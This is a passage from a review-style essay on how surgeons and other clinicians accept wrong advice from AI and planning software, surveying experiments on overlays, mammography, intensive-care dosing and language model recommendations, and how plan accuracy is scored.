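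The professors accepted the AI's answer in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. The lower rate doesn't prove that professors are better at resisting bad advice. They initially disagreed with the AI less often, and when they overruled it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

Surgeons can also follow a wrong suggestion from a person. OR Manager (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons solved clinical cases that came with an incorrect referral diagnosis. The researchers found confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in 26.3% of initial diagnoses and 19.5% of final ones, so the surgeons overcame some of the influence as they worked through the case. Comparing these rates with the 60.6% for incision overlays can't show that software is more persuasive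 than a colleague, because the tasks and the difficulty of the errors differ. The rates do suggest that some apparent trust in machines is a more general readiness to accept the first answer offered.

### Software that highlights organs during an operation

Experiments with deliberately planted errors show how surgeons respond to advice that is certainly wrong. Real software is usually partly right, and its errors can be hard to define. For example, an overlay may colour most of an organ but leave out the part that matters for the operation.

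In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) tested such an aid on 150 gastrointestinal surgeons in Japan. The surgeons watched recordings of keyhole bowel operations, in which a surgeon can damage the ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder) or the pancreas without noticing. Half watched the plain recordings, and the rest watched the same scenes with organs highlighted in colour by EUREKA, a commercial program. One of the researchers works for the program's maker but took no part in the statistical analysis.

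Each surgeon watched five clips of two to three minutes, once each and at normal speed. Three of the clips contained a real injury. The surgeons clicked when they thought an injury had happened and chose its type from a list. They could also record an injury at the end of a clip if they had missed the moment.

With the highlights, the share of surgeons who recognised the ureteral injury rose from 22.7% to 40.0% in a fairly routine operation and from 28.0% to 50.7% in a difficult one. For the pancreatic injury, it rose from 70.7% to 77.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surgeons using the aid did not report significantly more injuries in the two uninjured clips, so they were not simply clicking more.

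The routine operation is a useful test for errors of omission because the program highlighted part of the ureter but not the stretch that the operator had burned, which later leaked urine. Surgeons were better at spotting the injury with the highlights than without them, which would be unlikely if they had generally taken the absence of colour to mean that there was no ureter there. The coloured part may have helped them work out where the rest of the tube ran. But 60% still missed the injury with the highlights on, and the experiment cannot show how many of them the gap misled because no version coloured the whole ureter.

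Surgeons also tended to recognise injuries late. The researchers defined a window of 10 to 18 seconds for each injury, covering the movements that caused it. With the highlights, only 20.0% of surgeons marked the first ureteral injury within its window and 18.7% marked the second, compared with 5.3% and 4.0% without them. In both groups, 32.0% marked the pancreatic injury within its window. Many surgeons therefore recognised the damage only once its consequences appeared, too late to prevent the injury, although recognition could still lead to an earlier repair.

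The highlights were probably rough. Ryu and colleagues had no published accuracy figures for the ureter model they used, but a related model, built for hysterectomies, had a Dice coefficient of about 0.51. An earlier version of the pancreas model scored 0.61. Hip-planning software scores far higher on bone, but bone is much easier to outline than thin or soft structures. Surgeons can evidently benefit from a rough highlight, at least when it is meant to draw their attention to a structure. Software that sizes an implant from an outline needs that outline to be more accurate.

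Ryu and colleagues could not tell whether the colour showed surgeons where the organ was or just made them look there. To separate these effects, they would have needed another group whose videos had an eye-catching mark with no anatomical meaning. The surgeons also knew that some clips contained injuries, and they were not operating while they watched, so they were probably more watchful than they would be at work.

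Of the 150 surgeons, 53 held an advanced Japanese certificate in keyhole surgery, and their results differed from those of the other surgeons. The table shows the share of each group that recognised each injury.

| Injury | Certified, no aid | Certified, with aid | Not certified, no aid | Not certified, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 15.4% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 50.0% |
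| Ureter, difficult operation | 34.6% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 54.2% |
| Pancreas | 84.6% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 81.3% |

Surgeons without the certificate did better with the aid on all three injuries. Certified surgeons gained less on the ureter and did worse with the aid on the pancreas. Ryu and colleagues suggest that highlights may sometimes distract experienced surgeons or disrupt how they usually search the picture. If so, an aid could do harm without giving any wrong advice.

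The evidence for this is thin. The drop among certified surgeons, from 22 of 26 to 19 of 27, amounts to about four people and was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). A separate test found that the aid's effect on the pancreatic injury differed between the two groups (p = 0.035). But the researchers ran that test for each of the three injuries without adjusting for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 14% of the time. They treat the finding as a hypothesis, which needs to be tested in a new study with more certified surgeons and more than one pancreatic injury.

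### Trainees choosing where to cut

Sonoda and colleagues tested a different kind of highlighting on ten trainees who had each done 34 to 110 gallbladder removals. Their software colours the gallbladder's surface blue and an "alert zone" green. The alert zone, which the researchers based on an international guideline, is the tissue around the bile duct that a surgeon should be wary of cutting into. The trainees watched ten-second clips and answered questions about the final frame, such as whether a marked point was a safe place to start cutting.

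Correct answers about the incision point rose from 58% to 90% with the software, and those about the gallbladder's surface from 70% to 92%. In their discussion, however, the researchers give the unaided scores as 64% for the incision point and 62% for the surface, and the aided score for the surface as 88%. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but each percentage is based on only about 50 answers, so a difference of three or four answers changes it noticeably.

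Other features of the design probably made the gain look larger. Every trainee answered the unaided questions first, so practice may explain part of it. The questions also tested what the software displays, so once the danger zone was coloured green, a trainee could judge the incision point by checking whether it fell inside the colour. The results therefore show that trainees could read the overlay and were willing to follow it. They were right to follow it because it was mostly good. Its overlap with an expert's outline corresponded to a Dice coefficient of roughly 0.83 to 0.85.

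Trainees using the software still got about one in ten incision questions wrong. Sonoda and colleagues do not report whether the overlay was misplaced in those cases or the trainees misread a correct one, so their pilot does not show how often trainees over-relied on the software. They also excluded patients with moderate or severe gallbladder inflammation, whose anatomy is harder for both people and software to identify. Errors would be more common in those patients, and trainees who had learned to trust the green zone on easy cases would have little practice questioning it.

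Morais and colleagues' experiment with wrong overlays partly fills a gap in this pilot, since both experiments asked surgeons about incisions in the same operation. Trainees improved substantially with good advice, but surgeons rejected bad advice less than half the time. Such an aid could therefore raise a trainee's average performance and still lead to a serious error on the occasional difficult patient.

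Another team has registered a randomised trial of similar software in live operations. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists the trial as recruiting, with a target of 70 participants. One model colours safe areas green and unsafe ones red on a monitor in the operating room, while another gives written feedback on the surgeon's progress. Researchers cannot ethically mark an unsafe area green on purpose during a real operation, so to learn how surgeons respond to bad advice there, they will have to record the model's own errors and compare them with what the surgeon did next.

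### Surgeons judging a language model's answers

A surgeon may find a language model's recommendation convincing just because it reads well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes how Leon and colleagues studied this with five language models and 15 complex cardiac surgery scenarios. Surgeons rated the models' answers on ten dimensions that senior cardiac surgeons had chosen. They then saw reference answers from experts and could revise their ratings.

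After seeing the experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from positive to negative and 2.59% from negative to positive. On the five most heavily weighted dimensions, they changed 10.16% from positive to negative. Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was that the surgeons too often accepted plausible but incorrect reasoning.

This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. About 90% of ratings did not change. If most of the first ratings were positive, many more could turn negative than could turn positive. For example, suppose that 80% were positive and that both percentages are shares of all ratings. The surgeons would then have reversed about 9% of their positive ratings and 13% of their negative ones, and by that measure they had been slightly too harsh. A firm conclusion requires knowing how many of the first ratings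 were positive and how many were negative.

An expert's reference answer is also a form of advice. A surgeon who lowers a model's rating after seeing it may have noticed a real flaw, or may be deferring to the expert on a question where two approaches are defensible. To distinguish these cases, researchers could show some surgeons a reference answer that is wrong.

The models scored 0.920 out of 1 for understanding the scenario, but only 0.507 for patient safety and 0.549 for avoiding invented facts. A surgeon who reads an accurate summary of the case may therefore trust the recommendation that follows too much. The best model, OpenAI's O1, dates from 2024. Current models may well make fewer errors, but that would not by itself make surgeons better at noticing the ones that remain.

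Leon and colleagues measured approval of an answer, which is weaker evidence of reliance than acting on it, because a surgeon may rate a plan as acceptable and still choose another for their own patient. No published experiment appears to have asked surgeons to choose an operation, then shown them a wrong recommendation from a language model and recorded whether they switched.

### The missing experiment on preoperative plans

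The study closest to everyday planning was in lung surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a trial in which ten thoracic surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without an AI system that builds a 3D model of the lung. With the system, the surgeons chose the operation 8% more accurately and made 35% fewer errors in that choice. If the 8% means percentage points, they chose wrongly in about 23% of cases without the system and 15% with it. They also made 41% fewer errors about anatomical variants and finished planning in 25% less time.

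The aid helped these surgeons plan operations, but the totals do not distinguish errors they adopted from the model from errors they would have made anyway. Adopted errors can be a large share of the total even when an aid works well. Leivaditis and colleagues also describe a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee-ligament injuries, in which AI raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors.

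To measure over-reliance in planning directly, researchers would have to put known errors into preoperative plans and count how many surgeons approved them. The error might be a cup two sizes too large, a spinal screw whose path breaks through the bone, or a resection line too close to a tumour. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the rate at which surgeons approve faulty software plans is unknown.

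Such an experiment would put no patient at risk, because researchers could use scans from people who had already had their operations, but it would be hard to design. Few surgeons would make a gross error unaided, so if they accepted one, it would almost always be because of the software. But surgeons would also catch gross errors easily, and the result would reveal little about the subtler errors that matter in practice. With a subtle error, such as a cup one size too large, many surgeons might have chosen the same cup themselves, and some experts would not call it an error at all. The researchers would therefore need an unaided control group and a strict reference standard.

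The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 60% of surgeons approve a faulty plan and 40% make the same error unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers need about 97 decisions on faulty cases in each group. If one plan in 20 is faulty and each surgeon reviews 40 plans, a surgeon sees only two faulty ones, so each group needs about 49 surgeons. It needs more if some surgeons are consistently more trusting than others. Reviewing 40 plans at three minutes each takes two hours, whereas Ryu and colleagues asked their 150 volunteers to watch 10 to 15 minutes of video. Researchers could shorten the task by making a third of the plans faulty, but the surgeons might soon notice and check more carefully than they do at work.

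## What makes clinicians accept wrong advice

There is no experiment on faulty preoperative plans, so the best evidence on what makes people accept wrong advice comes from studies of other clinicians. Most of them were reading images or diagnosing patients, and some were choosing treatments. They had minutes for each case, while a surgeon planning an operation has days, and they could not check the advice against the exposed anatomy as a surgeon can during the operation.

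### Experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

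| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced group still did 37 percentage points worse when the suggestion was wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

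These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so each drop also includes the help from right suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The ranking by experience is more reliable, because all three groups did about equally well with right suggestions.

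Other studies also found that more experienced clinicians tended to be less swayed by AI. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the weight that experts gave the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and physicians on ear infections. On its index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis, students scored 1.4 and clinicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. Among 20 radiology residents judging written cases in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a higher level of training was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but the group was too small to estimate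 the size of the effect reliably.

Experienced clinicians can also be too slow to accept good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analyses a dermatology task in which misleading AI advice lowered professionals' accuracy only from 51.0% to 43.9%. They kept about 85% of their correct first answers when the AI contradicted them, but accepted correct advice in only about 10% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. In a separate art task for non-experts, people who coped best with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42). Resistance to bad advice may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to take advice, rather than good judgement.

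In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis. Specialists in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also missed correct diagnoses by rejecting the AI's advice. Otology professors were right in 78.7% of cases alone and 89.7% with the AI, whereas senior residents, who accepted its answers more readily, improved from 65.0% to 93.8%. The AI alone was right in 95.0% of cases. The study included only three professors, so their result may reflect those individuals more than their seniority.

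Junior clinicians can also compensate by asking for help. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated ward had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an actor playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

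The physicians were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. Juniors would have stopped 79% of the unsafe doses and seniors 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. If those requests count as catching the error, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe doses and seniors 91%.

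A senior surgeon's experience may help less with a software plan than a senior radiologist's does with a mammogram. Radiologists look for errors in the kind of image they read every day, whereas a surgeon may have done thousands of hip replacements but reviewed few 3D segmentations. The closest evidence comes from *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed rare conditions before and after seeing a language model's answers. The benefit of seeing those answers did not differ significantly with seniority (p = 0.10), but the researchers warn that their sample was probably too small to detect a difference. The sample also included no junior physicians.

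### Confidence

People who are confident in their answer before they see advice are less likely to change that answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Participants were right only 37% of the time on their own, so many of the answers they confidently kept were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found a much weaker effect among pathologists. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale lowered the weight they gave the AI by 0.03, a result of borderline statistical significance.

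Confidence after seeing the advice has the opposite relationship with reliance. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when they had the AI, and those who were more confident had moved further towards its estimate. This doesn't show that confidence made them rely on the AI, because adopting its estimate may have reassured them that the two estimates now matched.

Software can falsely reassure clinicians. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians assessing children for autism made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases where the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% of cases where it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the software than without it, but their confidence was not related to whether the software was right. A surgeon's certainty when approving a plan is therefore poor evidence that the plan is sound.

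Doubt is useful if it leads someone to check. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Festor and colleagues also found that the physicians most influenced by unsafe doses tended to be the ones who asked for help. Surgeons have an advantage because they can show a doubtful plan to a colleague days before the operation. But a surgeon who opens a finished plan may have no answer of their own to feel confident about, whereas the physicians had already chosen a dose.

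### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

With only 19 estimates in each condition and a wide spread among them, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is firmer. Across all the estimates, the average weight that experts gave the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Because the experts followed good and bad advice alike, the AI also reduced the effect of hurrying on their accuracy. Their average error grew significantly under the countdown when they worked without the AI,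 from 13.6 to 15.3 points, but barely changed when they had its advice.

Studies outside medicine have found conflicting effects of time pressure on reliance. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites several experiments in which people relied more on automated aids when hurried, while Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on them less. A countdown is also an artificial pressure. Clinicians usually hurry because more patients are waiting, and they can choose which cases to rush.

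A surgeon planning a routine hip replacement may have a week before the operation but approve the plan in two minutes between clinic appointments. Clinicians in the ear-disease study similarly had a minute for each image but took a median of three seconds, both alone and with the AI, and they reached the time limit in only three of the AI-supported readings. Surgeons face real time pressure in theatre, when the patient is under anaesthetic and they have to decide whether a poor fit means the plan was wrong.

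### Difficulty of the case and of spotting the error

A difficult case can make people rely on advice because they are unsure of their own answer, and it can also hide mistakes in the advice. In Festor and colleagues' study, the mistakes were easy to spot because the researchers defined unsafe doses as extreme overdoses or underdoses. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped.

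The physicians had also just chosen a dose themselves, so they could immediately see when the AI's recommendation conflicted with it. Eye-tracking data from 19 of them fit this explanation. They looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own, without investigating why the AI had suggested it.

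Even the unsafe doses influenced what physicians prescribed. The average weight they gave the AI's advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the unsafe doses were further from normal practice, the same weight could move a prescription further. Doses of the blood-pressure drug shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Similarly, a surgeon might reject a cup that is three sizes too large but still choose one that is a size too large.

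Clinicians accept less obvious errors more often. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot in which most participants were nurses, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Some may have sensed a problem without knowing the right answer. Dratsch's radiologists also had a harder task than the intensive-care physicians, because a wrong breast rating is less obvious than an extreme dose.

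These comparisons are only suggestive, since the participants, tasks and measures all differed, and none of the experiments varied the size of the error while keeping the cases and clinicians the same. If the pattern holds, surgeons will notice a grossly oversized stem in a hip plan but miss a pelvic landmark that is a centimetre out of place.

Seeing the bone during surgery helps the surgeon catch only some of these mistakes. A surgeon who has planned too large a cup can feel, while enlarging the socket, that it won't fit. But a cup at the wrong angle can fit as tightly as one at the right angle, and if the error came from the pelvic reference plane, a navigation system that uses the same plane will show the wrong angle as correct. With a custom cutting guide, the surgeon may notice the problem only after the first cut.

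### The software's earlier record

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience when to trust an adviser. They recruited 120 physicians through an online platform and analysed the answers of the 105 who passed the attention checks. The physicians saw 60 imaginary patients, one at a time, and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

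The classification was meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

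In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training did not prevent it.

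The physicians' treatment choices made the error harder for them to notice. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. Recovery rates among treated patients were also an unreliable guide, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the rates would often differ by 10 to 15 percentage points by chance.

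A physician who assumed at the start that the classification was sound therefore had some reason to keep believing in it. The researchers never described it as experimental, and they think participants probably assumed it had been validated. The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because after about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, a drug even half as effective as they believed would usually have produced a visible difference. But that mistake was mainly about the drug. The effect of the AI's label was the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

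Surgeons are in one respect worse off than these physicians, because a surgeon who follows every software plan never sees how the same patients would have done with a different one. Most hip replacements go well even if the cup is a few degrees off, and a dislocation may happen months later for reasons unrelated to the plan. A long run of good results can therefore build trust in a program without testing its advice. The implant's fit in theatre gives much quicker feedback, but mostly about whether the planned size was right.

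In other respects the experiment was harder than surgical practice, because physicians knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label and had no anatomy to check it against. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the result to real decisions. They also found that physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more. If that is generally true, asking surgeons whether they trust their planning software will not show which of them rely on it too much.

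People adjust when an AI visibly gets worse. In an experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the quality of the advice dropped partway through the task, and participants' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered. They could see that something had changed, whereas the classification given to Vinas's physicians was useless from the start.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier research showing that people consider a model less accurate if it fails on a task they think is easy. Surgeons may therefore keep trusting a program that misplaces a landmark on a badly deformed hip but stop trusting it after one error on a normal hip. That would be reasonable if most of their cases are easy.

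What people are told about a program's accuracy can influence them as much as the accuracy itself. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, volunteers classified images of dark and light cells with help from an AI. On images where its advice was misleading, volunteers told that it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told that it was "80% correct", an equivalent description, and 29% for those told nothing about its accuracy. The volunteers were not clinicians, and a surgeon who has used a program for years may pay less attention to one sentence about it.

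### The form of the advice

Software can mislead clinicians by failing to mark a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten people reading mammograms. The participants read the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

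When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The same people read the same mammograms both ways, so this is much better evidence of harm than comparing cases with right and wrong advice. The readers also made slightly fewer fixations on the images with the AI, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. That decrease seems too small to explain the additional missed cancers by itself. Some readers probably looked at the suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

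False alarms did not have the same effect. In cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and only 21% without it. The AI gave its marks scores, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, where the marks scored 35% and 10%, the number of readers who wrongly wanted to recall the patient fell from six to two with the AI's help. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, saw a definite category and often followed it when it was too high. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists had a bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for the most experienced.

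Errors of omission are a serious concern for surgeons. A program that flags doubtful landmarks will sometimes miss one, and the surgeon may then check that landmark less carefully than if the program had no flags at all. In the colorectal study by Ryu and colleagues, however, surgeons noticed more ureteral injuries with a partial highlight than with none. Incomplete marking can apparently help by showing surgeons where to look, but it can also hurt if they assume unmarked areas are safe.

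Written advice from a language model can persuade in a different way, because it comes with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

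About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18 points. Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained errors. If the other half were unaffected, the difference on the cases with errors was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

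No group in the Pakistan trial worked without the model, so its results cannot show how much of the physicians' deficit came from wrong advice and how much from the loss of right advice. Sánchez reports that in another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. If right advice helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, most of their deficit came from wrong advice. But they were different physicians working on different cases, and the model may have helped them more.

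These physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, other references to consult and training in how AI fails. A surgeon asking a language model for an operative strategy would be in much the same position, but could also examine the patient and look at the scans. That would help the surgeon catch a mistake about the anatomy, but would help less if the model had misjudged which of two reasonable operations was better. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the trial measured how physicians respond to mistakes, not how often a model makes them.

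The best format for an explanation may depend on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of non-clinicians, the format that misled people most often was written explanations for those without AI experience (73.3% of the time) and bar charts for those with it (59.0%).

Advice given in person had little effect in the intensive-care simulation. After physicians had decided whether to stop an unsafe dose, the actor playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change their minds. Only two of the 38, both juniors, accepted a dose they had wanted to stop. However, the physicians had already committed to a decision, and a nurse may have less authority on dosing than a manufacturer's engineer has on the plan for a custom knee guide.

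### How often the advice is wrong

Most of these researchers used advice that was wrong far more often than a surgeon would tolerate from planning software, because an experiment with rare errors needs far more clinicians.

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice | Comparison without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 correct ones | None |
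| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | None |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care physicians | 2 of 6 cases | Own dose just before |
| Nottingham mammography study | 10 mammogram readers | 28 of 60 cases | Same readers six weeks earlier |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors in about half of the images | Same experts at least two weeks earlier |
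| Ear-disease study | 13 ear specialists and residents | 5 of 100 cases | Same clinicians three months earlier |

Whether AI looks helpful or harmful in a study depends largely on how often its advice is wrong. In the ear-disease study, clinicians accepted 79.2% of the suggestions that conflicted with their own answers. They corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct answers, at most 13 of them because of wrong advice. Per 100 assessments, they gained about 29 correct answers and lost at most about one to wrong advice.

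If the same AI had been right only half the time, with errors independent of the clinicians', and the clinicians had accepted its advice as readily as before, they would have corrected about 15 errors per 100 assessments and made about 11 new ones. The study would then look like a warning about automation bias, even though the clinicians' habits were the same. An experiment with planted errors can show how people respond to an error, but estimating the effect on patients also requires knowing how often the real software makes one.

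People probably also respond differently when errors are rare, as they do with other rare targets. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, where only about 1% of cases then contained cancer. The radiologists also missed more of these cancers than they did in a laboratory set with many cancers.

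If faulty plans, like cancers, are missed more often when they are rare, experiments with frequent errors underestimate how often surgeons would approve them. Participants who see repeated errors also learn that the software is unreliable. For this reason, Festor and colleagues made the first recommendation safe for every physician, along with most of the others. In ordinary use, a surgeon might see 50 sound plans in a row and have no such warning.

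When unsafe advice is rarer, clinicians have less of it to catch, but they may miss a larger share. The intensive-care physicians accepted 17% of unsafe doses when a third of the advice was unsafe, or about 57 unsafe doses per 1,000 recommendations. If only 2% of the advice were unsafe and they stayed equally alert, they would accept about 3 per 1,000. If rarity made them four times as likely to miss each one, roughly the increase in the visual-search experiment, they would accept about 14. That is still far fewer than 57, but the physicians would be accepting about two-thirds of the unsafe doses they saw.

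## Software plans and surgeons' plans compared for accuracy

The more accurate the planning, the fewer faulty plans reach surgeons. Researchers have measured accuracy far more often than they have measured surgeons' reactions to errors, usually by comparing the implant sizes in a plan with the sizes the surgeon put in. Most of this work is on hip and knee replacement. The planners were surgeons, trainees or software working on real patients' images, so the results apply directly to surgical planning. However, these comparisons measure how well a plan predicts the implant the surgeon uses, which is not quite the same as how good the plan is.

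### How researchers score a plan

The usual measure of accuracy is the exact match, where the planned size equals the implanted size. A looser measure also counts plans that are one size off. Both can overstate a planner's accuracy when most patients receive the same size. In *Accuracy of 2D Digital Templating for Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Danacı, Dırvar and colleagues, 2026), a senior surgeon templated 50 severely dysplastic hips, in which the ball sits completely outside a socket that never formed properly. The surgeon's cup size was an exact match in 74% of the hips. But 38 of the 50 had received a 44 mm cup, so choosing 44 mm every time would have scored 76%.

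A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The senior surgeon's weighted kappa was 0.41 for cups and 0.43 for stems, although only 36% of the stems were exact matches. The implanted stems came in seven sizes and no one size predominated, so a match was less likely to occur by chance.

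Some researchers instead report the correlation between planned and implanted sizes. In *Consistently high accuracy of digital 2D templating in total knee arthroplasty*, El Kayali, Imtiaz and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 for femoral components in 424 knees. This correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because plans that were always one size too large would have a correlation of 1.

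Researchers report errors in angle and position in degrees or millimetres, but an average can hide the large errors that a surgeon most needs to catch. Duchniewicz, Shaaban and colleagues (2025), in *Inherent Bias in ROSA® Zimmer Biomet Pre-Op Planning*, compared a knee planner's measurements of leg alignment with senior consultants' measurements of the same X-rays. The software's readings leaned towards bow-leggedness by an average of 0.83 degrees. This average excludes four of the 55 knees, in which the software differed from the consultants by more than 4 degrees.

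When a plan is compared with X-rays taken after the operation, the measured error also includes the surgeon's departures from the plan. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning based automatic two-dimensional digital templating model*, tested an AI that templates knees from X-rays. Its implant positions were 3 to 4 mm from the final positions on average, but some of that gap may come from where the surgeon cut the bone.

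Researchers also check whether two planners agree with each other. In a study by Danacı and colleagues, a senior surgeon and a senior resident each calculated how much of the thigh bone to remove. Their answers agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with the length actually removed was only 0.54 for the surgeon and 0.40 for the resident. Both had applied the same formula to the same X-ray, so they tended to miss in the same direction. Agreement between planners shows that a method is repeatable but not that it is accurate, and the same is true of software that gives the same answer every time.

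### Two meta-analyses of hip planning

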